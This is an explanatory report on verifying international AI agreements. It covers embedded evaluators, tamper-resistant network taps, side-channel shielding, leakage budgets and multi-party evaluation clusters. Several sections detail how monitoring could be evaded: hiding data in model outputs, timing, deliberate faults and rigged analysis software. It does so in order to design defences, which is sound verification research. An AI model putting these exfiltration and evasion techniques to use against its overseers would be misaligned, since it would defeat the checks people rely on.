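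Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI. This is a single news report, and such guardrails need not include inspections. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

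### Outside evaluators on the company's machines

American AI companies have begun to accept outside auditing voluntarily. In late September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether its controls work as intended (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The clause on auditors does not mention equipment. The accord also sets no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

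Some companies have since accepted embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees use Anthropic's hardware and offices, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data or the model's architecture, the design that determines how its weights work together.

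OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Depending on the evaluation, their access may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research, one of the four, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it supplies Apollo's tools and computing power, while another evaluator, Goodfire, will use its own platform. It is unclear whose machines that platform will run on. OpenAI says no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

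The companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one measure under discussion is to have company employees watch the evaluators work, much as national escorts watch OPCW inspectors. Anthropic can also demand narrow redactions from METR's reports, but METR may question them publicly. METR is in a better position here than OPCW inspectors, who can record a host's refusals only in a confidential report.

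In terms of equipment, most of these evaluators resemble inspectors who borrow the host's instruments under paragraph 30. That may be enough when a company wants to find its own mistakes, because it would gain nothing by giving evaluators doctored machines. A government that suspects a rival of training a forbidden model can't assume the same goodwill, so it would want readings from equipment the rival doesn't control.

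### What an inspectorate might bring

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an agreement on AI, two of which require someone to bring devices into the cluster. One uses network taps, which copy or record the data on a cable, and the other uses sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The remaining four rely on whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence and security features in the host's own chips.

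*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes that states install verification hardware with a narrow purpose in data centres. They would also build a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where computers could check confidential records without exposing them. Cankaya's design includes a smaller version of this separate data centre, an evaluation environment on the host's site, and adds memory tests and sensors for radio and sound. Together, the three proposals suggest the following equipment.

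| Equipment | Claim it would check | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | The cluster did only the work that the host declared | A tap that has survived attacks by experts acting for either side |
| Power sensors | The declared work accounts for all the computing the chips did | A reliable estimate of how much power honest work needs |
| Radio and sound sensors | No data leaves by a route that avoids the taps | Defences that installers can add to a large existing site |
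| Memory tests | A machine holds the data the host says it holds, and nothing else | A demonstration that timing can tell one server from another |
| Evaluation environment | The host's records match its earlier hashes, and rerunning the work gives the same result | Small clusters that both sides can secure |
| Analysis software | The models, data and outputs comply with the rules | Tests that detect records designed to deceive |

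The power sensors allow a check like the mass balance at a chemical plant. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, and power readings suggest that they were busy for 90 per cent of a 30-day month, or 6.48 million chip-hours. The inspectorate reruns samples of the declared work and estimates that all of it needed 5.8 million chip-hours. The remaining 680,000 would keep more than 900 chips busy for the whole month, which is enough for the inspectorate to ask about. The host might reply, perhaps truthfully, that its programs were inefficient. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a task should run, and how much power it should draw, among the unsolved problems.

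In a memory test, the inspectorate's device requests a randomly chosen piece of the data a server is supposed to hold and times the response. By Cankaya's figures, a server can read its own working memory in about 0.1 microseconds, but needs one or two microseconds to fetch the same data from another machine. A late response therefore suggests that the data is stored elsewhere.

The same test can show that a server has no room for anything hidden. The inspectorate fills the memory with random numbers and asks for some of them back. If the server keeps one per cent of its memory for something else, it can't store one per cent of the numbers, and asking for 300 numbers at random would expose this about 95 per cent of the time. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes and filling their disks would take hours, so the host loses some working time. Cankaya knows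 of no experiment that has distinguished one server's memory from another's by timing the answers over a network.

None of this equipment can find a cluster that the host has not declared, just as testing the plant's scale can't reveal containers that are never weighed on it. To find undeclared clusters, an inspectorate would depend more on satellite images, intelligence and people willing to talk.

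The proposals are also at an early stage. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect hosts to be able to get round the technical measures until researchers make substantial progress. Their paper, which draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, had not gone through formal peer review when they released it. Both estimates are informed opinions about equipment that is mostly untested against a determined opponent.

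### The limits of the chemical precedent

The OPCW's 2010 specification requires notebook computers with at least 80 gigabytes of removable storage. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes and would fit on the smallest disk allowed. At two bytes per weight it would need 140 gigabytes, and the most advanced models are probably larger still, but modern notebooks usually hold several times the 80-gigabyte minimum.

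A chemical recipe also fits on that disk, but the host has a fair chance of finding it. An escort can look through the photographs and documents a team wants to take home, but nobody can read through 70 billion numbers, and a thief could scramble them to look like random data. At an AI cluster, the host would do better to let no storage leave. Cankaya's design follows this rule and keeps confidential data on the site even when it is encrypted.

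The taps would also stay in place for as long as the agreement lasts, because they have to record the cluster's traffic throughout, whereas an OPCW team normally takes its instruments home after a few days. Since only the tap's output leaves the building, the host doesn't need to do an exit check on the tap. But a hidden fault in the tap also has much longer to do harm. A device could leak 70 gigabytes over a year by sending about 18,000 bits per second, slower than a dial-up modem from the late 1990s. The host therefore has to control the tap's output continuously.

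The inspectorate also has less control over its device, which spends years in the host's building. The OPCW leaves instruments at plants that destroy chemical weapons too, but its inspectors stay there with them. Cankaya likewise assumes that seals are backed by constant monitoring with cameras, sensors or guards, and that the inspectorate knows who enters the data centre and which devices they touch.

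Approval would have to be much faster than it is at the OPCW. Cankaya wants equipment that states can deploy within weeks or months, but the OPCW took almost fourteen months to approve a temperature logger that nobody opposed. Analysis software is even harder to approve, because the rules and the AI systems both change. If programmers released a new version every month and approval took as long as it did for the logger, the approved version would be more than a dozen versions behind by the time inspectors could use it.

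One solution is to approve the hardware and the software separately. Cankaya would make the taps so simple that they run no changeable software, and put all the complicated analysis in the evaluation environment. States could then approve a tap once and update only the analysis programs. The OPCW already does something similar when it adds chemicals to its analysers' library without revising the instrument's specification. But the host would want to examine each version of an analysis program, because a new version could change what happens to every secret it reads, whereas a new library entry only lets an analyser recognise one more chemical.

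Slow approval does not have to destroy evidence. In Cankaya's design, the host keeps the records it has hashed, so inspectors can ask for one months later and examine it with software written in the meantime. A dispute over a software update then only delays a check, as long as the host still has the records. A host that wants to cheat also has to guess what future software will look for.

The hardest problem is detecting a sabotaged chip, which the airport check already does badly. An official can compare a serial number with a list, but a chip with a hidden circuit can have the right serial number. Opening the chip may not help either. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. They added no components and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would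 be very unlikely to reveal the change. A 70-billion-weight model would justify the expense of such sabotage, though a fertiliser recipe probably wouldn't.

### Three positions on trusting chips

Researchers disagree about what to do if neither side can be sure what is inside the other's chips. Some would try to build chips that both sides can trust. Harack and colleagues lean towards this approach, proposing narrow-purpose hardware and a data centre that both sides verify. They focus on hardware because AI depends on specialised chips, which are physical and so easier to control than data or algorithms. They also assume that an agreement might one day cover military and intelligence uses of AI, so the equipment has to protect very sensitive secrets. Baker and colleagues describe some of the work needed to make chips that both sides can trust. Engineers would publish designs that anyone can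 examine, then find a way to scan a finished chip to check that it matches its design.

A chip with a narrow purpose is easier to check, because a simpler chip has fewer places to hide a fault. But sabotaged dopants are a serious problem, since a scan of the chip's layout would not show them. The data centre that reruns AI work is also a much bigger undertaking than the small devices, because it needs powerful chips.

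A second approach is attestation, in which the host's chips sign statements about their own state, such as which software they are running. Baker and colleagues see several advantages in this. Some of the necessary features are already common because they protect against hackers, and the chip that does the work is in the best position to record it. They think such features could eventually leave less room for error than any external device. A host would also welcome having no foreign hardware in its building.

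But the inspectorate would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and perhaps that company's government. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial supplier to resist foreign intelligence services, let alone those of its own country. Baker and colleagues recognise this problem and add that states might have to replace chips that are not secure enough, which would be very expensive in a large cluster. They propose attestation as only one of six layers of verification.

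Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the third position and would avoid chips that two rivals must both trust. He urges researchers to give general-purpose chips of this kind a much lower priority. In his design, which builds on the hashing device he proposed with Kryś and other colleagues, each side trusts only its own processors, and nothing leaves until their results agree. Both sides need to trust only simple parts without any logic, such as glass that splits a beam of light.

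His main reason is time. New AI chips take years to design and manufacture, while ordinary components are available now, and he hopes to keep the cost below 10 per cent of the cluster's and ideally below 1 per cent. He also argues that the system does not need to be perfect if a cheat wants to stay hidden. Cheating does not pay when

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

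If a state would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it could gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10 per cent should deter it. This argument fails against a state that is willing to break the agreement openly. It is also weaker if the state can blame a mismatch on a technical fault, which Cankaya acknowledges as an open problem.

Cankaya's approach also needs constant physical monitoring and favours countries with a chip industry. He trusts a processor only if the side relying on it made it domestically, although he thinks a simple domestic processor could supervise faster foreign ones. Many countries would struggle to make even the simple one and would have to rely on a partner's.

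The three positions are closer than this suggests. Miles Brundage, who studies AI verification, is an author of both the Baker and the Harack papers, and Baker commented on Cankaya's draft. For a small device such as a tap, the first and third positions lead to similar hardware, because both favour a chip that does very little. They differ most over the evaluation environment, where somebody has to rerun demanding AI work on powerful chips while the host's secrets are inside. One machine that both sides trust would be simpler to operate. But if two rivals want an agreement within a year or two, Cankaya's approach looks more realistic, because it avoids a problem that nuclear specialists have failed to solve for decades.

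## Installing measurement hardware when neither side trusts the other's chips

A network tap on every cable that leaves an AI cluster would give an inspectorate a record of everything the cluster sends out, but it would also be a foreign device ideally placed to steal from the host. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a tap, called a Secure Gateway Device, that should work even if each side distrusts every chip the other supplies. The inspectorate's chips measure the traffic, the host's chips check what the inspectorate's chips send out, and the inspectorate's chips check that the host has not interfered.

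### How a hash leaves the building

The gateway goes at the edge of the data centre, just inside the point where the host decrypts messages from the internet. The AI chips behind it must have no other connection to the outside world. The host doesn't have to alter those chips, and a large site can divide its traffic among many gateways.

Networks carry data in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and other delivery details, and a payload, which holds the content. The inspectorate's processor in the gateway hashes the payloads of an agreed number of packets at a time. Each hash then leaves in four steps:

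1. The hash processor sends the hash down an optical fibre that carries nothing else.
2. An optical splitter sends the same light down a second fibre to the host. The host has its own copy of the traffic, so it calculates the hash itself and compares the two.
3. The light travelling towards the inspectorate enters a relay that the host controls. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and sends the same bits on with its own laser, at times the host chooses.
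4. A second splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the hash processor, which checks that the relay changed nothing.

The comparison in step 2 works because a given payload has only one correct hash, so the host would see a mismatch if the hash processor sent stolen data instead. A standard hash is 32 bytes long, so sending out a 70-gigabyte model would take about 2.2 billion false hashes. A very short secret might still get out before the host noticed the mismatch. The host could presumably prevent that by having its relay hold each hash until the comparison finishes.

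A device can send the right bits and still hide information in the timing or physical properties of the light. Comparing bits would not reveal this, so the relay passes on only the bits. The tap doesn't timestamp its hashes, because it could hide information in the last few digits, which nobody could check. Instead, each side records when it receives a hash.

Without the second splitter, the host could use its relay to change or drop hashes. The hash processor would detect this, but its only link to the inspectorate runs through the same relay. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the open questions. He suggests that the taps could regularly sign a summary of all hashes to date, so that a missing hash would show up later.

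Hashes can also reveal data if each covers too little of it. Chatbots often send an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model has only about 200,000 tokens to choose from, so the inspectorate could try them all. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one fast hashing chip could work out any sensible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing packets in larger groups, such as a hundred at a time.

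### Cleaning the traffic

The inspectorate mainly worries that the host will run a forbidden model and hide the results in ordinary traffic. If the host hides them in payloads, a later check of its records may expose them. But the gateway doesn't hash headers or timing, so Cankaya and colleagues add an "active warden", a component that rewrites packets as they pass. It fills unused space with zeros, sends packets on a fixed schedule and replaces any header value the sender could have chosen freely.

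Some header values protect a connection from hijackers only if outsiders can't predict them, so the warden has to replace these with random numbers. But whoever picks the random numbers can hide a message in them. The two sides therefore produce them together:

1. Each side's device picks a number and sends the other side a hash of it, which commits the device to that number.
2. Once both hashes have arrived, each device reveals its number, and the other checks it against the hash.
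3. Both devices combine the two numbers digit by digit, writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ.

If the host picks 1011 and the inspectorate picks 0110, the result is 1101. In practice the numbers would be much longer, so that nobody could guess them from their hashes. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its number before it sees the other's. A device could still withhold its number when the outcome is unfavorable, so the two sides would have to count withheld numbers as faults. To avoid delaying the traffic, the devices prepare the numbers in bulk and use them in strict order. Each side can watch the warden's output through a splitter to confirm that the warden used the right number.

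Some messages have to travel inwards, such as a request from the inspectorate to check a certain record. The host wants to be sure that nothing comes back along the same fibre. Cankaya proposes a one-way link, also called a data diode. The sending device has a laser but no light detector, while the receiving device has a detector but no laser. Between them is an optical isolator, a passive part that lets light through in only one direction. Splitters let the host watch for light going the wrong way. A faulty isolator alone would not cause a leak, because the receiving device has nothing to transmit with.

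### One message through the gateway

Suppose a chatbot answers two customers, one in 120 tokens and the other in 70. Each token travels in its own packet, and the two sides have agreed to hash 150 packets at a time. For simplicity, the steps below follow only the hashes of outgoing traffic.

1. The first question arrives. The host decrypts it, the warden cleans the header, and the gateway passes it to a server.
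2. The server's answer comes back through the gateway as 120 packets, which the warden also cleans.
3. The gateway combines these with the first 30 packets of the second answer and calculates one hash. The answers continue to the customers.
4. The hash passes through the first splitter, the relay and the second splitter. Both sides store it with its time of arrival.
5. The host records that this hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. It keeps both answers and both questions.
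6. Months later, the inspectorate picks this hash at random and asks for the data behind it. The host must supply records that produce the same hash, and the evaluation environment then checks them, partly by rerunning the work.

Until the check, the inspectorate has only a string of digits, so it can't tell whether the packets contained a chatbot's answer or a file download. In practice, packets from many conversations would be mixed together, so the host's records would be much longer than in this example.

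### What both sides have to inspect

The gateway divides its parts into those that both sides must trust and those that only one side has to trust.

| Part | Who has to trust it | How the other side protects itself |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters and isolators | Both | Both inspect them |
| Cabling and enclosures | Both | Both inspect them |
| Hash processor | Inspectorate | The host recalculates the hashes |
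| Relay | Host | The inspectorate's processor compares what goes in with what comes out |
| Random-number devices | Each side trusts its own | Each result depends on both numbers |
| AI chips | Host | The inspectorate checks records of their work |

The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. If a thorough examination would destroy it, Cankaya suggests installing a spare and taking the original to a laboratory. Cabling matters just as much, because a splitter on the wrong cable is useless. Neither side has to open the other's processors, so the gateway largely avoids the nuclear inspectors' dispute over who examines a device last.

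Each side still has to trust its own chips, and some of them are complex. A tap needs a transceiver to read the light in a fibre. The transceiver converts between light and electrical signals and contains a sophisticated signal processor. According to Cankaya, securing the supply chain of such a processor takes years and expensive facilities, even if only one country's security agencies have to trust it. That would make it hard to meet his aim of deploying the system within weeks or months, unless states already have suitable parts.

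### What it would cost and what exists

No prototype of the complete gateway is known, so the figures for its cost, storage and leakage are estimates. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The parts would cost less than the engineers' time.

They assume a cluster of 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes of text stored per token. The host would have to store about 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. This excludes servers, electricity and spare copies, but the assumptions are deliberately wasteful, and better data formats could reduce the total by several orders of magnitude.

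The inspectorate would need 200 petabytes of storage a year if the gateway hashed every packet separately. Hashing 150 packets at a time would reduce this to about 1.3 petabytes, which fits on 48 of the same drives, and would make the packets' contents harder to guess. However, each later check would have to cover more work.

The team has run the gateway only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 million bits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion bits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Dedicated hardware is much faster than Python, and engineers have already built several of the components. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and time the traffic on its network. This shows that such devices can keep up with heavy traffic, but the exchange runs both the network and the taps, so it doesn't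 have to worry that someone else will use the taps to spy on it.

The warden is less advanced. Cankaya believes the best one so far is a network switch that researchers reprogrammed. For a treaty he would prefer a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase, but nobody has built a warden with one yet.

The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo does not describe either project as a test of the full gateway.

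A simpler device may be enough if an agreement only has to prevent training. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer questions, so limiting the speed of their connections can block training while still allowing the chips to answer questions. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished the two, and says that Amodo has built a prototype limiter. A limiter would not show which model the chips were running or what the model was doing.

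### The leakage budget

Cankaya and colleagues want to make leaks too slow to be useful, since they consider it futile to try to stop every bit from escaping. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) provides a suitable limit. It surveys side channels, the unintended paths by which information could bypass the taps. Cankaya wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so it is not an independent endorsement of his design.

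Sending a 70-gigabyte model out at 5 kilobits per second would take about 3.5 years, by which time the model would probably be out of date. The model contains 560 billion bits, which would take 112 million seconds to send at that rate.

That limit applies to leaks around the gateway. Much more could leave through it, hidden in the answers that a model gives to customers.

| Route | Estimated rate | Time to move 70 gigabytes |
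|---|---|---|
| Variation in model outputs | 40 million bits per second | Just under 4 hours |
| Leaks around the gateway, at the proposed limit | 5,000 bits per second | About 3.5 years |
| Pretended hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day | More than a million years |

The first figure is a worst case for 200,000 chips working at full capacity, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. Rerunning a model doesn't always give the same output, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the remaining uncertainty could be used to hide about 0.1 bits per token. Multiplying the three numbers gives 40 million bits per second. The estimate assumes that inspectors rerun samples of the work. If they didn't, the rate could be at least 200 times higher.

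This leak is so much larger than the others that closing them would achieve little if it stayed open. The team hopes to shrink it by making reruns match exactly. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a related design that also doesn't rely on the other side's hardware, starts from the same quantity. The better a permitted computation predicts each token, the less information the host can hide in it.

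Even the 5-kilobit limit protects large files better than small ones. A page of 3,000 characters could leave the cluster in about five seconds. A host that secretly used its cluster to answer one valuable question could therefore get the answer out. Cankaya and colleagues accept that the gateway alone can't prevent this. Other checks would have to show that the chips had no time for the extra work.

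The two sides would also have to agree on whether the limit applies to each group of racks or to the whole site, because the same limit is much weaker when it applies to each group. MIRI aims for a few kilobits per second in and out of racks or groups of racks. In its example, a group has eight racks and 576 chips, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 174 groups. If each group leaked 5 kilobits per second out of the building, together they could move 70 gigabytes in about a week, though the building should block some of that.

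### How noise limits a leak

A physical law, the Shannon-Hartley theorem, sets the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry information:

C = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the range of usable frequencies in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the signal power divided by the noise power. A defender can therefore slow a leak by narrowing the frequency range, weakening the signal or adding noise.

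MIRI applies the formula to power cables. Suppose a filter leaves 10,000 hertz usable and a hidden signal is as strong as the noise. Then *S*/*N* is 1, log₂(2) is 1, and the cable could carry up to 10,000 bits per second. The 64 such cables in MIRI's group of eight racks could together carry up to 640,000 bits per second, far above the limit.

If the inspectorate adds noise 1,000 times as strong as the signal, the maximum falls to 10,000 × log₂(1.001), or about 14 bits per second for each cable and 920 for all 64 together. Real equipment would carry less. But to add enough noise, the defender has to know how strong the hidden signal could be, and that depends on what sensors and inspections can detect.

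### Shielding, filters, sensors and inspection

MIRI's survey covers leaks by radio, light, sound, electrical conduction and people carrying things out. It proposes several layers of defence for each group of racks.

- **Shielding.** A sheet-metal enclosure blocks radio and much of the sound. Cables, air and water enter through ducts with at least two right-angle bends. Air gaps between racks and soft mountings under them reduce vibration.
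- **Filtering.** Filters remove high-frequency signals from the power cables. The cooling water falls through air inside a transparent tank, which interrupts both sound and electrical signals and makes a hidden cable easier to see.
- **Added noise.** Transmitters inside the enclosure drown out any remaining radio signals, and similar devices treat the power cables.
- **Sensors.** Antennas and microphones listen for signals that have no reason to be there.

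The inspectorate can use noise and sensors together because it controls both. It can subtract its own noise from what the sensor picks up, a technique that ordinary radios have used to weaken noise by a factor of about 8,000. It can also pause the noise briefly and listen. To stay hidden, a host then has to send a signal so weak that it carries very little information.

Inspectors can test an enclosure by switching on a transmitter inside and measuring how much of the signal escapes. They can look for equipment that doesn't belong in a server rack, or X-ray a part and compare the image with one of a known-good part. Taking servers apart would reveal more, but it would interrupt the host's work and may destroy expensive hardware, so inspectors could do it only to a small sample.

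The proposals haven't settled how much the host should know about what the sensors can detect. MIRI suggests keeping their full sensitivity secret, because a host that doesn't know their limits will be more cautious. But a very sensitive antenna next to the servers might also pick up the host's secrets. In Cankaya's overall design, both sides check that the sensors behave as specified, and the sensors send the inspectorate only an alarm. It is hard to see how the inspectorate could keep a sensor's capabilities secret if the host must be able to check the sensor against its specification.

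MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' $32 million cost. The range is wide largely because manufacturers mostly make the best power filters by hand, to order, so their price if mass-produced is uncertain. Guards and inspections would cost extra. The survey is better evidence that the defences are affordable than that they work together, because it took only three weeks and nobody has built the example.

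### Where the gateway could fail

The gateway is useless if the host can move data another way. Shielding and sensors make that harder, but only at a declared cluster. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the online version of Cankaya's working paper, argued that both sides would at least need a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that hidden data centres were a very important problem but left them out of his design, saying the solutions were more political than technical. The gateway also does not limit hidden messages going into the cluster, since customers can write whatever they like.

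Someone could also sabotage the equipment before it arrives. If the host tampers with the inspectorate's hash processor, the processor would have to produce false hashes that still matched plausible records months later, because the inspectorate would notice if the hashes stopped. If the inspectorate supplies a malicious processor, the host should catch it by recalculating the hashes. FPGAs help both sides, because a saboteur at the factory can't know what circuits the buyer will put on the chip. The weak point is probably installation, when someone could connect a cable in the wrong place. Cankaya has not yet worked out how to install the taps securely or supply them with power.

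False alarms may be harder to handle than sabotage. In the storage example, grouping 150 packets at a time would still produce about 42 trillion hashes a year. If ordinary hardware faults spoiled just one in a trillion, the two sides would have about 42 unexplained mismatches a year. Treating each one as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but if the two sides ignored them, a real cheat could blame faulty hardware. Cankaya wants engineers to identify typical false alarms before deployment, and the two sides to agree on stages of investigation that end by identifying a cause. He also proposes a limit on faults, because a device can leak one bit through a deliberate failure. He doesn't specify what an investigation would involve, which is the most difficult part, so diplomats would have to settle it.

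All of this depends on guards, since a bribed guard could bypass every splitter in the building by letting in someone with a portable drive. Cankaya proposes using guards and inspectors from different backgrounds who also watch one another, which makes bribery harder but requires permanent staff at every site. This work also seems to be behind schedule. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo's own review rated both physical security and assurance that taps are correctly installed as "not on track".

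### Would a purpose-built chip be simpler?

The gateway needs many parts because the two sides have no single chip they both trust. If they had one, a narrow-purpose verification chip of the kind Harack and colleagues favour could clean the traffic, hash it and send out the result. The sides would have fewer parts to install and guard, and there would be no disagreements between rival processors.

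The difficulty is proving that the chip deserves that trust. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), by Ilhan, Withers, Gietz and Harack, surveys ways to check a chip's design and manufacture. As Cankaya and colleagues summarize it, the survey concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a very capable opponent. Harack also led the proposal for narrow-purpose hardware, so this conclusion comes partly from a proponent of the idea. A combination of techniques might still succeed, but a software update can't repair a sabotaged chip, so a mistake would mean replacing the chip at every site.

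Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* suggests that the logic of its taps could also be simple enough for people to inspect physically. The main difference between the two approaches is that, if inspection missed something, the host might never find out that a single trusted chip was leaking, but in the gateway it would still see a false hash through its splitter.

Cankaya and colleagues say that chips with open designs and supply chains would add another layer of protection to the gateway, although it doesn't depend on them. States could install the gateway with the chips each side already trusts and replace them with purpose-built ones if engineers learn how to verify them. Keeping the splitters would still make sense after that, because they cost little and would expose a fault in the new chips too.

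## Bringing inspection software into an isolated cluster

The network taps only produce hashes. To check whether the host kept to an agreement, someone has to analyse the records behind those hashes, using programs that will read some of the host's most valuable secrets. The inspectorate needs to know that nobody has rigged these programs to overlook violations, and the host needs to know that the programs do only the agreed analysis.

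### What the host can check

Programmers write software as source code, and a tool called a compiler turns it into a file of instructions for the machine. A reviewer who has read the source still has to confirm that the file came from it. This is harder than it sounds, because compiling the same source twice can give two different files. Some tools insert the date, for example, or the name of the folder they ran in. A reproducible build removes such differences, so the same source always gives the same file, bit for bit. The two sides can then approve a program in four steps:

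1. They agree on the source code and on the exact versions of the compiler and other tools.
2. Each side compiles the program on its own computers, and they compare the hashes of the two files.
3. If the hashes match, each side adds a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can calculate for that file but that anyone can check.
4. When the file arrives at the cluster, a small device checks both signatures and refuses to load the program if either is missing.

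Cankaya thinks a very simple device could do the last step, even if the program is complex. The host also gets its own verified original to compare with, which the OPCW's software rules do not guarantee. Both sides could still use the same sabotaged compiler, which would add the same hidden instructions to both files, so the hashes would match.

A matching hash proves that a file is the approved one, but an approved file can still do harm. For example, a program might be meant to report whether the work in each record used a model on the allowed list. The host's reviewers miss an extra rule deep in its source. For record 4471, the program answers "yes" if the first binary digit of the model's weights is 1, and "no" if it is 0. Both sides compile the program, get a hash beginning 7c1e, and sign the file. The host calculates the hash again at the cluster and gets the same result, but the program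 will still leak a digit of the weights when the inspectorate asks about record 4471. Conversely, correcting a spelling mistake in an error message would change the hash completely without making the program more dangerous.

Running the program on several computers would not expose the rule, because they would all give the same false answer. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides' computers to share little code. If the host writes its own program to the same specification, that program will lack the extra rule, and the two answers about record 4471 may differ. But programs without such a rule can also disagree about borderline cases. They are unlikely to disagree about whether a model is on a list, but quite likely to disagree about whether a conversation helped someone plan a fraud.

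### Inside the evaluation environment

Since reviewers will miss some flaws, the evaluation environment limits what a flawed program can send out. In Cankaya's design, it consists of at least three small clusters inside the host's data centre, separated from the rest of it by their own air gap. The host trusts one cluster, the inspectorate another, and a third party the last. The clusters' parts come from different supply chains. The installation might fit in three server racks, so it is much easier to guard than the data centre.

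Optical splitters give all the clusters the same input. A check has six steps:

1. The inspectorate names some past hashes and sends them in through a one-way link.
2. The host supplies the records behind those hashes, a description of each, and the technical details that the clusters need to repeat the work.
3. Each cluster recalculates the hashes and reassembles the network packets into files, such as a customer's question and the model's answer.
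4. Each cluster re-runs the work and compares the result with the record.
5. Each cluster checks whether the work followed the rules.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result leaves through a relay and splitters like those on the taps, and both sides receive it.

If the clusters detect no violation, the result can be just the list of hashes that the inspectorate asked about. If they detect one, the result can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. The records stay inside in either case.

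A hash rarely covers exactly one file. In the earlier chatbot example, one hash covered the whole first answer and 30 packets of the second, so an inspector who wanted to check the second answer would need the next hash too. The host can help by labelling the hashes, for instance as a chatbot's answer or a file download. The inspectorate doesn't have to trust the labels, because the environment can check them against the records.

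If the host can't supply a record, or the record doesn't match its hash, the check ends early and the host fails. If the re-run gives a different result from the record, the host may have lied about the work or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the clusters' results differ, and in that case no result leaves the clusters.

Each cluster re-runs the work on a fast commercial chip that nobody has to trust, paired with a small, simple computer that its owner trusts. The small computer gives the chip the inputs but not the result that the host claimed, then compares the chip's result with the claimed one. A sabotaged chip that had the claimed result could return it without doing the calculation.

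The closest working precedent that Cankaya found is TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back its output until the results match. Its developers tested it in simulation and built a prototype sentry from 3,543 lines of hardware code. But TrustGuard depends on one sentry that everyone trusts, so it does not show that rivals' computers could check each other. Cankaya still has to work out how to supply power securely to his own environment and whose device should feed data and programs into it.

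### Leaking one bit through a deliberate fault

A malicious cluster can leak information even if it can't change the wording of a result. Suppose the inspectorate's cluster has read the host's records and is programmed to reveal whether the host has started a certain military project. If the host hasn't, the cluster gives the correct verdict and the result leaves as usual. If the host has, the cluster gives a wrong verdict, so the clusters disagree and no result leaves. The inspectorate learns about the project from the missing result. The rule about record 4471 could leak a digit in the same way, even if the host's cluster ran an honest program.

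Cankaya proposes a limit on faults to contain such leaks, and the two sides would investigate any device that exceeded it. A computer inside the evaluation environment can read the host's secrets and pick the most valuable fact to leak. According to Cankaya, a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter here. The gateway's limit of 5,000 bits per second is far higher because it is meant to protect whole models.

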